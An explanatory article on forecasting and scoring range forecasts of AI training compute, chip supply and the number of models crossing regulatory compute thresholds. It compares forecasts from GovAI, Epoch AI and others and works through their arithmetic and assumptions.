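# Making and scoring range forecasts of AI compute, capabilities and model counts

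## The quantities being forecast and the forms a forecast takes

Many forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) concern measurable quantities: the computing power that goes into a model, the number of AI chips in the world, the number of very large models, and how well models do on tests. Research organisations and individual forecasters publish these forecasts for dates from a few months to several years ahead, usually as a range or a probability. Once the date has passed, anyone can score the forecast against the outcome, but to do so fairly they need to know which quantity the forecaster meant and how the forecaster expressed uncertainty.

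### Four quantities

Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train one model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second, so a cluster that sustains 10^19 FLOP per second for 116 days performs about 10^26 FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) puts the largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so Gemini Ultra was one order of magnitude larger than a model of 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

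Forecasters measure the world's stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents (H100e) because chips differ widely in speed. The reference chip is Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research organisation Epoch AI, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has a peak rate about 2.3 times the H100's, so one million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. These figures are based on chip specifications, and real performance can differ. The database also includes some chips that are ready for installation but not yet running in a data centre, and it does not explicitly subtract chips that owners have retired.

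A model count is the number of models whose training compute exceeds a fixed threshold. Kumar and Manning cite April 2025 estimates of about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP and 2 above 10^26. The count depends on what qualifies as one model. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts only new training runs. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built its R1 model by further training its V3 model, so the two count as one. A regulator who counts every variant on the market would get a higher number.

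Capability measures describe what a model can do, regardless of the resources used to build it. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, and a model's score is commonly the percentage it solves. A task time horizon measures capability by how long tasks take people. If an AI system succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, its 50% time horizon is two hours.

### Why governments count large models

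Regulators want to identify the models that pose the greatest risks, but risk is hard to measure before a model is in use. Training compute correlates with capability and is easier to quantify, so some governments have written compute thresholds into their rules as a first filter.

Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu), a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which brings it under the Act's requirements for models with systemic risk. Those requirements have applied since August 2025. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

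The Commission can change the 10^25 figure by delegated act, without a new law. According to MLex, a regulatory news service, France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although he expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The Act's first substantive amendment came in July 2026, but according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the provisions on general-purpose models continue to apply as planned.

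In the United States, the 10^26 threshold came from the AI Diffusion Framework, an export-control rule that the Department of Commerce issued in January 2025. The rule classed models above the threshold as "controlled models" and would have required authorisation to export their weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). The department never enforced the rule, and two days before the compliance date of 15 May 2025 it announced that it would not, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The announcement did not repeal the rule, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, treated it as still legally in effect in its decision of 12 May 2026, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026).

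The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the old framework in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a new rule on exports of advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's law firm alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), confirms that the rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The control on model weights ended with the framework, according to a summary by another law firm, Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Forecasts from 2025 that cite the framework as the reason for counting models above 10^26 FLOP are therefore out of date on the law, but the change doesn't affect how hard the counts are to check.

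A regulator with a fixed threshold needs to know how many models will cross it. Kumar and Manning warn that a government that underestimates the number may hire too few enforcement staff or burden far more companies than it intended. Their median forecast was that 165 models would cross the EU threshold by the end of 2028, compared with about 30 as of April 2025.

The number of models above 10^25 FLOP differs from the number that the EU regulates. Some large models are available only outside the EU, such as in China, and others came out before the obligations began. Kumar and Manning were also unsure whether image and video generators would count as general-purpose models. The rules may also apply to companies that modify someone else's model, and a count of training runs leaves those companies out.

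### The forms of a forecast

Kumar and Manning ran a simulation 1,000 times to forecast the number of models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026, and obtained the numbers 12, 24 and 38. As an example, the table restates their forecast in five forms and adds a scenario from Epoch AI for the same quantity and date.

| Form | Models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Point estimate | 24 |
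| Prediction interval | 12 to 38, with 90% probability |
| Set of quantiles | 5%: 12; 50%: 24; 95%: 38 |
| Full distribution | A probability for each possible count: 0, 1, 2 and so on |
| Probability of a yes-or-no event | At most 5% that the count exceeds 38 |
| Scenario | About 80, if investment booms and many developers train models near the largest size |

A point estimate is a single number. It is easy to quote, but it doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster is or whether the number is a median, a mean or another kind of average. If a forecaster thinks 10, 20 and 60 models are equally likely, the median is 20 and the mean is 30, and either could appear in a headline as "the forecast". Kumar and Manning's point estimate of 24 is a median, but they ask readers to rely on the full interval instead.

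A prediction interval has a lower bound, an upper bound and a stated probability that the outcome will fall between them. A range such as 12 to 38 is of little use without the probability, because giving it at 99% is a much stronger claim than giving it at 50%. The usual 90% interval leaves a 5% chance that the outcome falls below the lower bound and a 5% chance that it falls above the upper one. Many forecasters, including Kumar and Manning, also call such a range a "confidence interval". In statistics, a confidence interval is properly a range for a fixed unknown, such as the average height of a population, while a prediction interval is a range for a future observation.

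The bounds of such an interval are quantiles. The 5% quantile is the value below which the forecaster puts 5% of the probability, and the 50% quantile is the median. For counts, which are whole numbers, the 5% quantile is the smallest count with at least 5% of the probability at or below it. The range from 12 to 38, both ends included, then holds at least 90% of the probability. Adding the median, 24, shows how the probability divides inside the interval, with roughly 45% on each side.

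A full distribution assigns a probability to every possible outcome. Simulation can approximate one. If 30 of 1,000 runs end with exactly 20 models, the estimated probability of 20 models is 3%. Readers can calculate any quantile from a full distribution, but three quantiles aren't enough to reconstruct it because many different distributions can share them. With a 95th percentile of 38, the top 5% could all lie between 39 and 45 or stretch to 200 without changing the published numbers. That difference matters to an agency that has to plan for an extreme case.

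Some forecasters instead answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than 30 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026. A full distribution gives the probability of yes, but the three quantiles only show that it is between 5% and 50%. To get a single figure, a reader must assume how the probability is spread between 24 and 38 models. Spreading it evenly over the counts gives about 31%, and over their logarithms about 28%. The forecaster chose neither figure, so an analyst who scores the forecast on this question is partly scoring their own assumption.

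A scenario gives the number that would follow if certain things happened. Epoch AI published three, labelled "conservative", "median" and "aggressive", with about 10, 30 and 80 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. The outer two represent "plausible extremes", but Epoch AI gave no probability that the outcome would fall between them. Each scenario has its own 80% interval, but that interval covers only uncertainty in the inputs shared by all three, such as how long the largest training run lasts. It does not include the chance that the scenario is wrong about investment. So the greater width of the 10 to 80 range, compared with Kumar and Manning's 12 to 38, does not show that Epoch AI was less certain.

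### Ratios and logarithms

Training compute has grown exponentially. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the largest training run grows by a factor of 4.6 each year. From a starting point of 10^26 FLOP, it would reach 4.6 × 10^26 after one year, 2.1 × 10^27 after two, and 9.7 × 10^27 after three. The third year adds more than twenty times as much compute as the first, so the early years would look flat on a chart with a linear scale.

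The logarithm to base 10 turns repeated multiplication into repeated addition. The logarithms of the same four values are 26, 26.66, 27.33 and 27.99, rising by about 0.66 each year. Steady growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the distance between two values depends only on their ratio.

Errors in such forecasts multiply too. If a forecaster expects growth of 4 times a year and the true figure is 5, then after three years the forecast is 64 times the starting value and the true value is 125 times, so the forecast is low by a factor of about two. Starting from a model ten times larger would make the error in FLOP ten times greater but leave that factor unchanged. The same reasoning applies to estimates of the chip stock. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's chip database span a factor of about two, or roughly 1.5 times in either direction from the median.

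Model counts follow this pattern less strictly. In the Kumar and Manning forecast for the end of 2028, the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the number of models above 10^26 FLOP are 45, 81 and 148. The outer quantiles are 36 below the median and 67 above it, but each differs from the median by a factor of about 1.8, so the interval is almost symmetric in ratios. The interval for the end of 2026 is closer to symmetric in absolute numbers. Its outer quantiles are 12 below and 14 above the median of 24, while the ratios are 2.0 and 1.6. One would expect ratios to fit the longer forecast better, because errors in a growth rate have more years to compound.

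Logarithms are also undefined at zero, and a count of zero is a real possibility for very high thresholds. For models above 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026, the three quantiles were 0, 2 and 5. Benchmark scores pose a different problem because they are capped at 100%, so a model at 60% cannot double its score. Time horizons have no such cap, and a logarithmic scale suits them well.

### Cumulative and yearly counts

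Kumar and Manning's forecast of 24 is a cumulative count of the models above 10^26 FLOP released by the end of 2026. A yearly count would include only the models released during 2026. Unlike a cumulative count, a yearly count can fall. Part of a cumulative forecast is also already known when it is made; for example, the first two models were out when Kumar and Manning published in April 2025.

The two are easy to confuse because they often appear in the same publication. Kumar and Manning also forecast how many models will be released within one order of magnitude of the largest model to date, and their quantiles for 2026 are 6, 15 and 29. These figures count only models released that year, and the threshold rises as the largest model grows. The 15 and the 24 therefore differ in both period and threshold.

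Subtracting one year's cumulative forecast from the next year's does not always give the forecast for new models. The median cumulative counts above 10^26 FLOP are 7 for the end of 2025 and 24 for the end of 2026, but the median number of new models in 2026 may not be the difference, 17. Likewise, the 95% quantiles are 11 and 38, and their difference, 27, is the 95% quantile for new models in 2026 only if the simulated futures rank in the same order by models through 2025 and by additions in 2026. A future with few large models in 2025 and many new ones in 2026 breaks that order. To forecast yearly counts correctly, the forecaster has to subtract within each simulated future and then take the quantiles.

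## Forecasting how many models will pass a compute threshold

Kumar and Manning published a detailed forecast of model counts in April 2025 with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, and Epoch AI published another at the end of May. Both extrapolate past trends. Kumar and Manning forecast how much computing power developers will use for training, then work out how many models that would be enough to train. Epoch AI forecasts how many models developers will release and how large the largest will be, then counts how many exceed the threshold.

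For the end of 2026, the two methods give similar medians of 24 and about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP. For the end of 2028, their medians differ by almost a factor of two.

### Dividing up a compute budget

Kumar and Manning begin with the total computing power the world uses for AI, which they expect to grow by a factor of about 4.1 each year. That rate is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 (from a forecast of chip supply) and 6.3. The lower estimate gets three times the weight, so the average is (3 × 3.4 + 6.3) / 4.

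Only part of this computing power goes into training, because companies also need chips to run finished models for their users. Kumar and Manning assign 40% of the total to training at first and 30% later. In the year the share drops, training compute grows by a factor of about 3.1 (4.1 × 30/40) instead of 4.1.

They then divide the training compute among models. The year's largest model gets between 5% and 50% of it, and they allocate the rest by model size. The share of training compute that goes to models smaller than a fraction x of the largest model's size is x^k, where k ranges from 0.9 to 1.1. On logarithmic scales, this rule is a straight line with slope k.

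With k = 1, models within one order of magnitude of the largest get 90% of the compute, and smaller models get the other 10%. The larger models' share is 87% at k = 0.9 and 92% at k = 1.1, so k makes little difference near the top. k matters more for the number of smaller models. Each order of magnitude below the top holds about 1.26 times as many models as the one above it at k = 0.9, and about 0.79 times as many at k = 1.1.

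Their figures for 2023 are simple enough to work through by hand. Developers spent 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP on training that year. The largest model, Gemini Ultra, took 5 × 10^25 of it, or 37%. About 90% of the total went to models within one order of magnitude of Gemini Ultra, as the rule predicts for k = 1. The number of such models follows in four steps:

1. Take 90% of 1.35 × 10^26, which is 1.215 × 10^26 FLOP for all models between 5 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^25.
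2. Subtract Gemini Ultra's 5 × 10^25, which leaves 7.15 × 10^25 for the others.
3. Find the average size of the others. With k = 1, models are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and the average over one order of magnitude is 39% of the largest, or 1.95 × 10^25.
4. Divide 7.15 × 10^25 by 1.95 × 10^25 to get 3.7 models, and add Gemini Ultra for a total of 4.7.

The same steps give the number of models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. That threshold was 20% of Gemini Ultra's training compute, so 80% of the compute went to models above it, and the answer is 3.3 models. Fractional counts are averages.

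For future years, nobody knows the largest model's share or the slope. Kumar and Manning therefore varied both across their 1,000 simulation runs.

The number of models near the largest depends strongly on the largest model's share of compute. With k = 1 and a 50% share, the hand calculation gives 3 models within one order of magnitude of the largest. With a 5% share it gives 44, because 95% of the compute is left for other models, and each of them is smaller.

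The effect on the number of models above an absolute threshold is weaker. Suppose developers spend 10^28 FLOP on training in a year and the threshold is 10^26. A 50% share gives about 5 models above the threshold and a 5% share gives about 31, a sixfold difference instead of a fifteenfold one. With a smaller share, more models are close in size to the largest, but the largest is smaller and therefore closer to the threshold.

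When the threshold is close to the size of the largest models, the effect can reverse. If total training compute is only 10^27 FLOP and the largest model's share is 5%, that model uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP and no model reaches 10^26 FLOP, while a 50% share gives about two models above that threshold. This helps explain why Kumar and Manning's 5% quantile for the number of models above 10^27 FLOP at the end of 2026 is zero.

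### Sampling from a population of models

Epoch AI first estimates the compute of the largest training run from its hardware cost, computing speed per dollar, and length. At the start of 2025, a leading cluster cost roughly $3 billion. An H100 cost between $24,000 and $48,000 including its share of servers and networking, and a run lasted about 100 days.

At $36,000 per chip, $3 billion buys about 83,000 H100s. Each has a peak rate of 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, and Epoch AI assumes that training achieves 20% to 60% of the peak. At 40%, the cluster sustains about 3.3 × 10^19 FLOP per second, or about 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP over 100 days.

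All three inputs grow over time. In the median case, speed per dollar improves about 1.3 times a year and training runs get about 13% longer each year. Run length is uncertain because competition encourages companies to release models often. Runs stay at 100 days at the 10th percentile, while at the 90th they lengthen by 31% a year at first and level off after 2030 at about nine months.

Epoch AI worked out how much investment in the largest run must have grown to explain the historical growth in training compute of 4.6 times a year, and got about 3 times a year. The median scenario therefore extrapolates past training compute, and splitting that growth into three inputs adds no independent evidence that the growth will continue.

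The published figures are also not quite consistent. To get from $3 billion at the start of 2025 to the median scenario's $200 billion by 2030, investment would grow by a factor of about 2.3 a year, so it must fall below its trend at some point before then. This is partly because Epoch AI cut the 2030 figure from about $300 billion after checking how much electricity its scenarios would need.

Epoch AI estimated the sizes of other models relative to the largest run, which sets the upper limit. It fitted a growth trend to the training compute of notable models in its dataset from 2010 to 2024, recorded how far each model was above or below the trend, and rescaled the results so that the largest equals 1. The resulting distribution has a few models near the top and many smaller ones.

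Epoch AI separately sets the number of models with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, because the distribution doesn't determine it. It then reshapes the distribution to match that number, without changing the total number of models. Finally, it draws the year's models at random from the reshaped distribution and counts those above the threshold.

Its scenarios differ in investment, the total number of notable models, and the number with compute near that of the largest run. The table gives the values of these inputs for 2030 and the resulting cumulative counts.

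| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster, 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, models with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

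In the conservative scenario, developers finish the clusters already under construction, and then investment stops growing. Each year has only three or four more notable models than the year before. Linear growth fits the data from 2010 to 2024 slightly better than exponential growth, but exponential growth fits better if the data start in 2000.

The number of notable models grows by 18% a year in the median scenario and 25% in the aggressive one. The rates differ because the number of notable models with known training compute has fallen slightly since 2021. In the aggressive scenario, the whole decline is due to reporting delays, which are common because a paper may take years to collect enough citations to qualify as notable.

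### Which inputs matter most

The largest cluster costs 33 times as much in the aggressive scenario as in the conservative one, but the number of models above 10^26 FLOP is less than nine times as high, even though the other two inputs also rise. Epoch AI tested each input separately by moving it from its low value to its high value, holding the others constant, and measuring the change in the number of models above that threshold.

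At first, the number of models that use nearly as much compute as the largest run has a large effect on the count. By 2030 it has little effect, because the largest runs use far more than 10^26 FLOP and most models that pass the threshold use much less compute than those runs. The total number of models becomes more important over the same period, as 10^26 FLOP goes from the training compute of the largest models to that of an average notable model.

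The shape of the distribution matters throughout. Epoch AI compared the shapes from 2010 and 2017, two very different years, and found that choosing between them could change the predicted counts by up to a factor of two. Investment matters less than the shape or the total number of models, and speed per dollar and the length of the training run hardly matter.

So a forecaster who knew exactly how much the largest cluster would cost could still be far off on the count. Changing one input at a time also misses how inputs could change together. For example, high investment might lead to better chips, which might make long training runs less attractive. Epoch AI notes that its model doesn't include these links.

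### Why absolute counts climb while relative counts stay level

A regulator could also use a threshold that stays one order of magnitude below the largest training run. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 14 to 16 models will pass such a threshold each year from 2025 to 2028, with no strong upward trend. They expect the yearly number of models above a fixed threshold to keep rising over the same period.

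The 2023 example shows why. The table extends it by three years, with total training compute growing by a factor of 4.1 each year, the largest model's share fixed at 37%, and k = 1. The table only illustrates the rule and leaves out the full forecast's changes in training share and random draws.

| | 2023 | 1 year later | 2 years later | 3 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total training compute (FLOP) | 1.35 × 10^26 | 5.5 × 10^26 | 2.3 × 10^27 | 9.3 × 10^27 |
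| Largest model (FLOP) | 5 × 10^25 | 2.05 × 10^26 | 8.4 × 10^26 | 3.4 × 10^27 |
| New models within one order of magnitude of the largest | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| New models above 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 10.9 |
| Cumulative models above 10^25 FLOP, from 2023 | 3.3 | 9.3 | 17.8 | 28.7 |

When total compute and the largest model's training compute grow by the same factor, the training compute of every other model in the calculation grows by that factor too. The ratios between models stay the same, and so does the number of models within one order of magnitude of the largest.

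A fixed threshold, by contrast, falls further below the largest model each year. The range of sizes between the two widens by a factor of 4.1, so the yearly count rises by about 2.5 models. Because this increase is roughly steady, the cumulative count grows faster than a straight line but slower than an exponential. Kumar and Manning describe the same pattern in the version of their forecast they presented at a 2025 machine-learning workshop. Epoch AI's counts also accelerate without growing exponentially.

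In past data too, once one developer had trained a model at a given scale, others followed at an increasing rate. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) counted 81 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP by the end of March 2024, including 21 released in 2022 and 42 in 2023. They also listed 86 models that might have passed the threshold but whose developers had published too little to confirm it. By May 2025, Epoch AI counted at least 324 models that were likely above 10^23 FLOP.

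The median count for a relative threshold stays level from year to year, but the count in any single year is hard to predict. Kumar and Manning's 90% interval for 2026 runs from 6 to 29 models, a factor of almost five, because the count depends heavily on the largest model's share. In the hand calculation, a share of 16%, the midpoint between 5% and 50% on a logarithmic scale, gives 13 models, which is close to their median.

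A relative threshold would suit a regulator that can examine only a limited number of models. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They also recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They note that if compute for the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, even a threshold that officials review every six months has to allow for that compute to double between reviews.

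Erben and colleagues see several problems with tying the threshold directly to the largest known run. Companies planning a model wouldn't know whether the rules would apply to it, because a competitor's announcement could move the threshold before release. A leading company could also time its disclosures to influence where the threshold falls. And as training methods improve, models below a rising threshold could become as capable as models it once covered. They lean towards having an expert body assess the threshold continuously.

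### The two forecasts side by side

Both forecasts cover models above 10^26 FLOP, so their cumulative counts are directly comparable. Epoch AI gives its counts for the start of a year, and the table lists them under the end of the previous year.

| Date | Kumar and Manning: median and 90% interval | Epoch AI: median scenario |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 7 (95% quantile: 11) | About 10 |
| End of 2026 | 24 (12 to 38) | About 30 |
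| End of 2028 | 81 (45 to 148) | Between 137 and 158, interpolated |
| End of 2029 | Beyond the forecast period | 235 |

The figure for the end of 2028 is an interpolation between Epoch AI's counts of 80 at the end of 2027 and 235 at the end of 2029. If the count accelerates over that period, the figure must be below the arithmetic mean of the two counts, 158. If the count grows more slowly than an exponential, the figure must be above their geometric mean, 137. Most of the range from 137 to 158 is inside Kumar and Manning's 90% interval, but all of it is far above their median.

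Different growth rates explain only a small part of the gap. From 2025 to 2028, growth of 4.6 times a year multiplies the largest run's compute by 97. Kumar and Manning's growth in total compute multiplies training compute by about 52, after accounting for the fall in training's share from 40% to 30%. The first figure is 1.9 times the second, a difference of about a quarter of an order of magnitude. Under Kumar and Manning's rule, one order of magnitude contains about 15 new models a year, so the faster growth would add only about four models in 2028.

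The larger disagreement is about models well below the largest run. In Epoch AI's median scenario, 11 models have at least a tenth of the largest run's compute in 2030. That number grows 11% a year, which implies about 8 in 2027. The scenario's cumulative count rises by about 50 during 2027, so roughly 42 of the new models must have less than a tenth of the largest run's compute. With k = 1, Kumar and Manning's rule gives about as many models between a hundredth and a tenth of the largest run's compute as above a tenth. They therefore expect more models above a tenth than Epoch AI does, and fewer between a hundredth and a tenth.

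The forecasts also differ on how much compute the smaller models use. If those 42 models are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale over the second order of magnitude, they need about 1.6 times the compute of the largest run. Total training compute in Epoch AI's median scenario is about five times the largest run, so these models use about a third of it. Under Kumar and Manning's rule, all models of that size and smaller use about 10%. Data on how developers divide their training compute could therefore help show which forecast is closer, even before the count is known.

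Correcting for what each forecast counts would probably widen the gap. Epoch AI counts only notable models with a published or estimated training compute. This leaves out few models near the frontier, where models usually qualify as notable because of their cost or performance, but it leaves out most models further down. In May 2025, at least 324 models were above 10^23 FLOP, but only 84 of them were notable and had specific compute estimates. Epoch AI warns that two to three orders of magnitude below the frontier, the full number could be four or more times its projection. In its median growth scenario, 10^26 FLOP will be that far below the largest training runs by 2028.

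### What each range leaves out

Kumar and Manning's 90% interval reflects uncertainty about the largest model's share and about how compute is divided among the rest. It also depends on a single central path, with growth of about 4.1 times a year, the blend of 3.4 and 6.3. Someone who instead thought there was a 75% chance of growth at 3.4 and a 25% chance of growth at 6.3 would have two separate paths. After four years, total compute would be 134 times its starting level on the slower path and 1,575 times on the faster one. At 15 models per order of magnitude, the gap between the paths adds up to roughly 40 models over the four years, which is large compared with a median of 81.

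The assumed split between training and other uses could also be wrong. Companies might put far less than 30% of their computing power into training if user demand grows quickly, or more if larger models prove especially profitable. The distribution rule could change too, for example if developers find that many mid-sized models serve their customers better than a few very large ones.

According to Epoch AI's sensitivity analysis, the distribution of compute among models is the only input covered by its 80% intervals that has much effect on the forecast. Investment and the total number of models can also change the forecast considerably, but Epoch AI varies them only between scenarios, so the intervals don't cover them.

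The outer scenarios also combine extremes. The conservative one assumes low investment, few models in total and few models near the top, and Epoch AI says that low investment with so much of it concentrated in the largest run isn't necessarily likely. If each input had a 10% chance of being that low and the inputs were independent, all three would be that low together in only one case in a thousand. But disappointing progress in AI could reduce both investment and the number of new models, which would make the combination more likely. Without an estimate of how closely the inputs are linked, nobody can convert the range from 61 to 528 into a prediction interval.

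Epoch AI also leaves out wars, natural disasters and the effect of regulation itself. A developer might train a model just below a threshold to avoid its rules, which would make the count above the threshold lower than the compute trend suggests. Legal definitions could raise the count, because Epoch AI counts new training runs, while EU guidelines also treat a modified model as a separate one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

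A third forecast, by Erben and colleagues, is far less certain. They used Epoch AI's data to project the cumulative number of models above 10^25 FLOP for August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026. Their intervals across the three dates range from 25 to 2,007 models, a factor of 80. Kumar and Manning's interval for the same threshold at the end of 2028, which is later and presumably harder to forecast, ranges from 103 to 306 models, a factor of three.

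The low end of Erben and colleagues' range is hard to defend, because Kumar and Manning had already cited about 30 models in April 2025 and a cumulative count cannot fall. Epoch AI's list contains 33 publicly disclosed models above that threshold. The high end would require developers to release almost 2,000 more in just over a year. A range that wide would do little to help an agency decide how many staff to hire.

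### Evidence from 2026

Forecasts published in 2026 have been less detailed. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass the EU threshold but gave no interval or exact date, so his forecast cannot be scored precisely.

Newer data from Epoch AI's *Data Insights* show that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If that continues, the total stock of computing power will eventually grow at about the same rate. One of the main assumptions of Kumar and Manning's 2025 forecasts was that all AI computing would grow much faster, by a factor of 4.1 a year, and even their lower estimate was 3.4.

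Chip sales show how much computing power companies could use, while Kumar and Manning forecast how much they do use. Companies can temporarily increase training compute faster than the chip supply grows, either by running chips more efficiently or by moving them from other work.

If total AI computing grew only 2.5 times a year, Kumar and Manning's assumed total would be about 2.7 times too high after two years. For a threshold well below the compute of the largest models, their rule would give about six fewer new models in the second year. The reduction could be larger for 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026, because that threshold is still close enough to the compute of the largest models that slower growth would delay many developers' first models above it.

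## Forecasting chip supply and the largest training run

In April 2025, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimated that the world's AI computing power would grow by a factor of 2.25 a year through December 2027, based on how many chips factories could make and how fast those chips would be. That same month, Kumar and Manning assumed a factor of 4.1 a year. Over three years, their rate gives a total six times as large as Dean's rate does. Dean wrote the forecast for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It also covers the leading AI company's chips and training runs.

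### Multiplying growth rates

Forecasting by decomposition means splitting a quantity into factors that are easier to estimate separately, then multiplying the estimates. Dean splits growth in chip supply into chip efficiency, the processing performance per unit of chip area, and chip production, the total area of chips made. Efficiency grows by a factor of 1.35 a year and production by a factor of 1.65, so chip supply grows by a factor of 2.23 a year, which he rounds to 2.25.

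He took the efficiency rate from Epoch AI's historical trend and checked it against Nvidia's plans. He expected Nvidia's Rubin chip to be the standard by 2027 and six times as fast as the H100. Rubin also has about 2.4 times the H100's area, so performance per unit of area improves only 2.5 times in three years, or about 1.35 times a year. Without dividing by area, he would count the larger area twice, once as a faster chip and once as extra production.

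| Year | Chip area made (in H100-sized chips) | Efficiency (H100 = 1) | Chips made in the year (H100e) | Stock at the end of the year (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 million | 0.66 | 2 million | 4 million |
| 2024 | 5.5 million | 0.9 | 5 million | 8.5 million |
| 2025 | 9 million | 1.22 | 11 million | 18 million |
| 2026 | 16 million | 1.64 | 25 million | 40 million |
| 2027 | 25 million | 2.4 | 60 million | 100 million |

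Multiplying area by efficiency gives the chips made in the year. Efficiency in 2027 is a little above the trend because Dean expected AI companies to design more of their own specialised chips by then. The stock is the year's new chips plus those from earlier years, including about 2 million H100e from before 2023, minus chips that have been in use for more than roughly four years.

A third factor is the leading company's share of the world's chip stock, which Dean expected to grow about 1.5 times a year. The company's computing power would then grow 2.25 × 1.5, or 3.4 times a year. He used OpenAI as the example, with 5% of the world's stock at the end of 2024 and up to 20% three years later.

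### The parts in shortest supply

Making an AI chip requires three main inputs. Logic wafers are the silicon discs on which a manufacturer, usually the Taiwanese company TSMC, makes the processors. High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips that feeds data to the processor quickly. Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory. Every chip needs all three, so the input in shortest supply limits production.

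Dean ruled out wafers as the limit before 2028. TSMC's most advanced production lines made about 2.5 million wafers in 2023, enough for 70 million H100-sized chips, and AI chips used about 3% of those wafers. Even if AI chip production doubled every year, it would need no more than about 40% of those lines' capacity by 2027.

Packaging and memory were much tighter. Capacity for each had grown about 2.5 times in 2024, but suppliers were planning for growth of only about 1.6 times a year after that. Dean thought they would beat their plans and double capacity each year. He then divided by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make, which gave growth of roughly 1.65 times a year for both.

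His forecast depends heavily on that judgement. Dividing the suppliers' planned 1.6 by 1.2 would have given production growth of 1.33 times a year and total growth of 1.8 times a year. Over three years, yearly output would then have grown 5.8-fold, compared with 11-fold in his forecast.

Using the same rate for both components also makes the forecast slightly optimistic. Suppose packaging and memory are independent, and each is equally likely to grow faster or slower than 1.65 times a year. The chance that both grow at least that fast is then only one in four, so the median growth rate for finished chips is below 1.65.

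Later data support his choice of bottlenecks. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced logic production. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main limit in late 2024 and early 2025, followed by memory, which should stay scarce through 2027.

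Wafers were easier to get because AI chip designers could outbid makers of phones and PCs for existing capacity. Epoch AI expects wafers to become a more serious limit over the next few years, as AI takes a larger share of the most advanced production. Dean similarly expected wafers to slow production growth to about 1.25 times a year after 2027.

He was also right that suppliers would beat their plans. According to industry estimates used by Epoch AI, TSMC's packaging capacity grew by a factor of about 1.9, from 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to between 65,000 and 75,000 a year later. The market for high-bandwidth memory grew by a similar factor, from $18 billion to $35 billion, although higher prices could explain part of that growth.

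### How small errors compound

The table below applies slightly different growth rates to the same starting point of 5 million H100e made in 2024, a stock of 8.5 million, and a 5% share for the leading company. For simplicity, it ignores retired chips.

| Yearly growth in efficiency, production and the leader's share | World stock, end of 2027 (H100e) | Leader's chips, end of 2027 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
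| 1.25, 1.5 and 1.4 | 68 million | 9 million |
| 1.35, 1.65 and 1.5 (Dean) | 100 million | 17 million |
| 1.45, 1.8 and 1.6 | 145 million | 30 million |

Each alternative rate is within 10% of the original, but the highest figure for the leader's chips is three times the lowest. The world stock varies only by a factor of about two, because it depends on two growth rates instead of three.

These rows assume that all the errors go in the same direction. Independent errors would partly cancel, and errors in some factors may tend to go in opposite directions. Faster chips tend to be harder to make, for example, so higher-than-expected efficiency could come with lower-than-expected production. But strong demand for AI could raise both production and the leading company's share. Dean published single numbers without a prediction interval, so a scorer can measure how far off his forecast was but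 not whether he was overconfident.

### The forecast against measured chip sales

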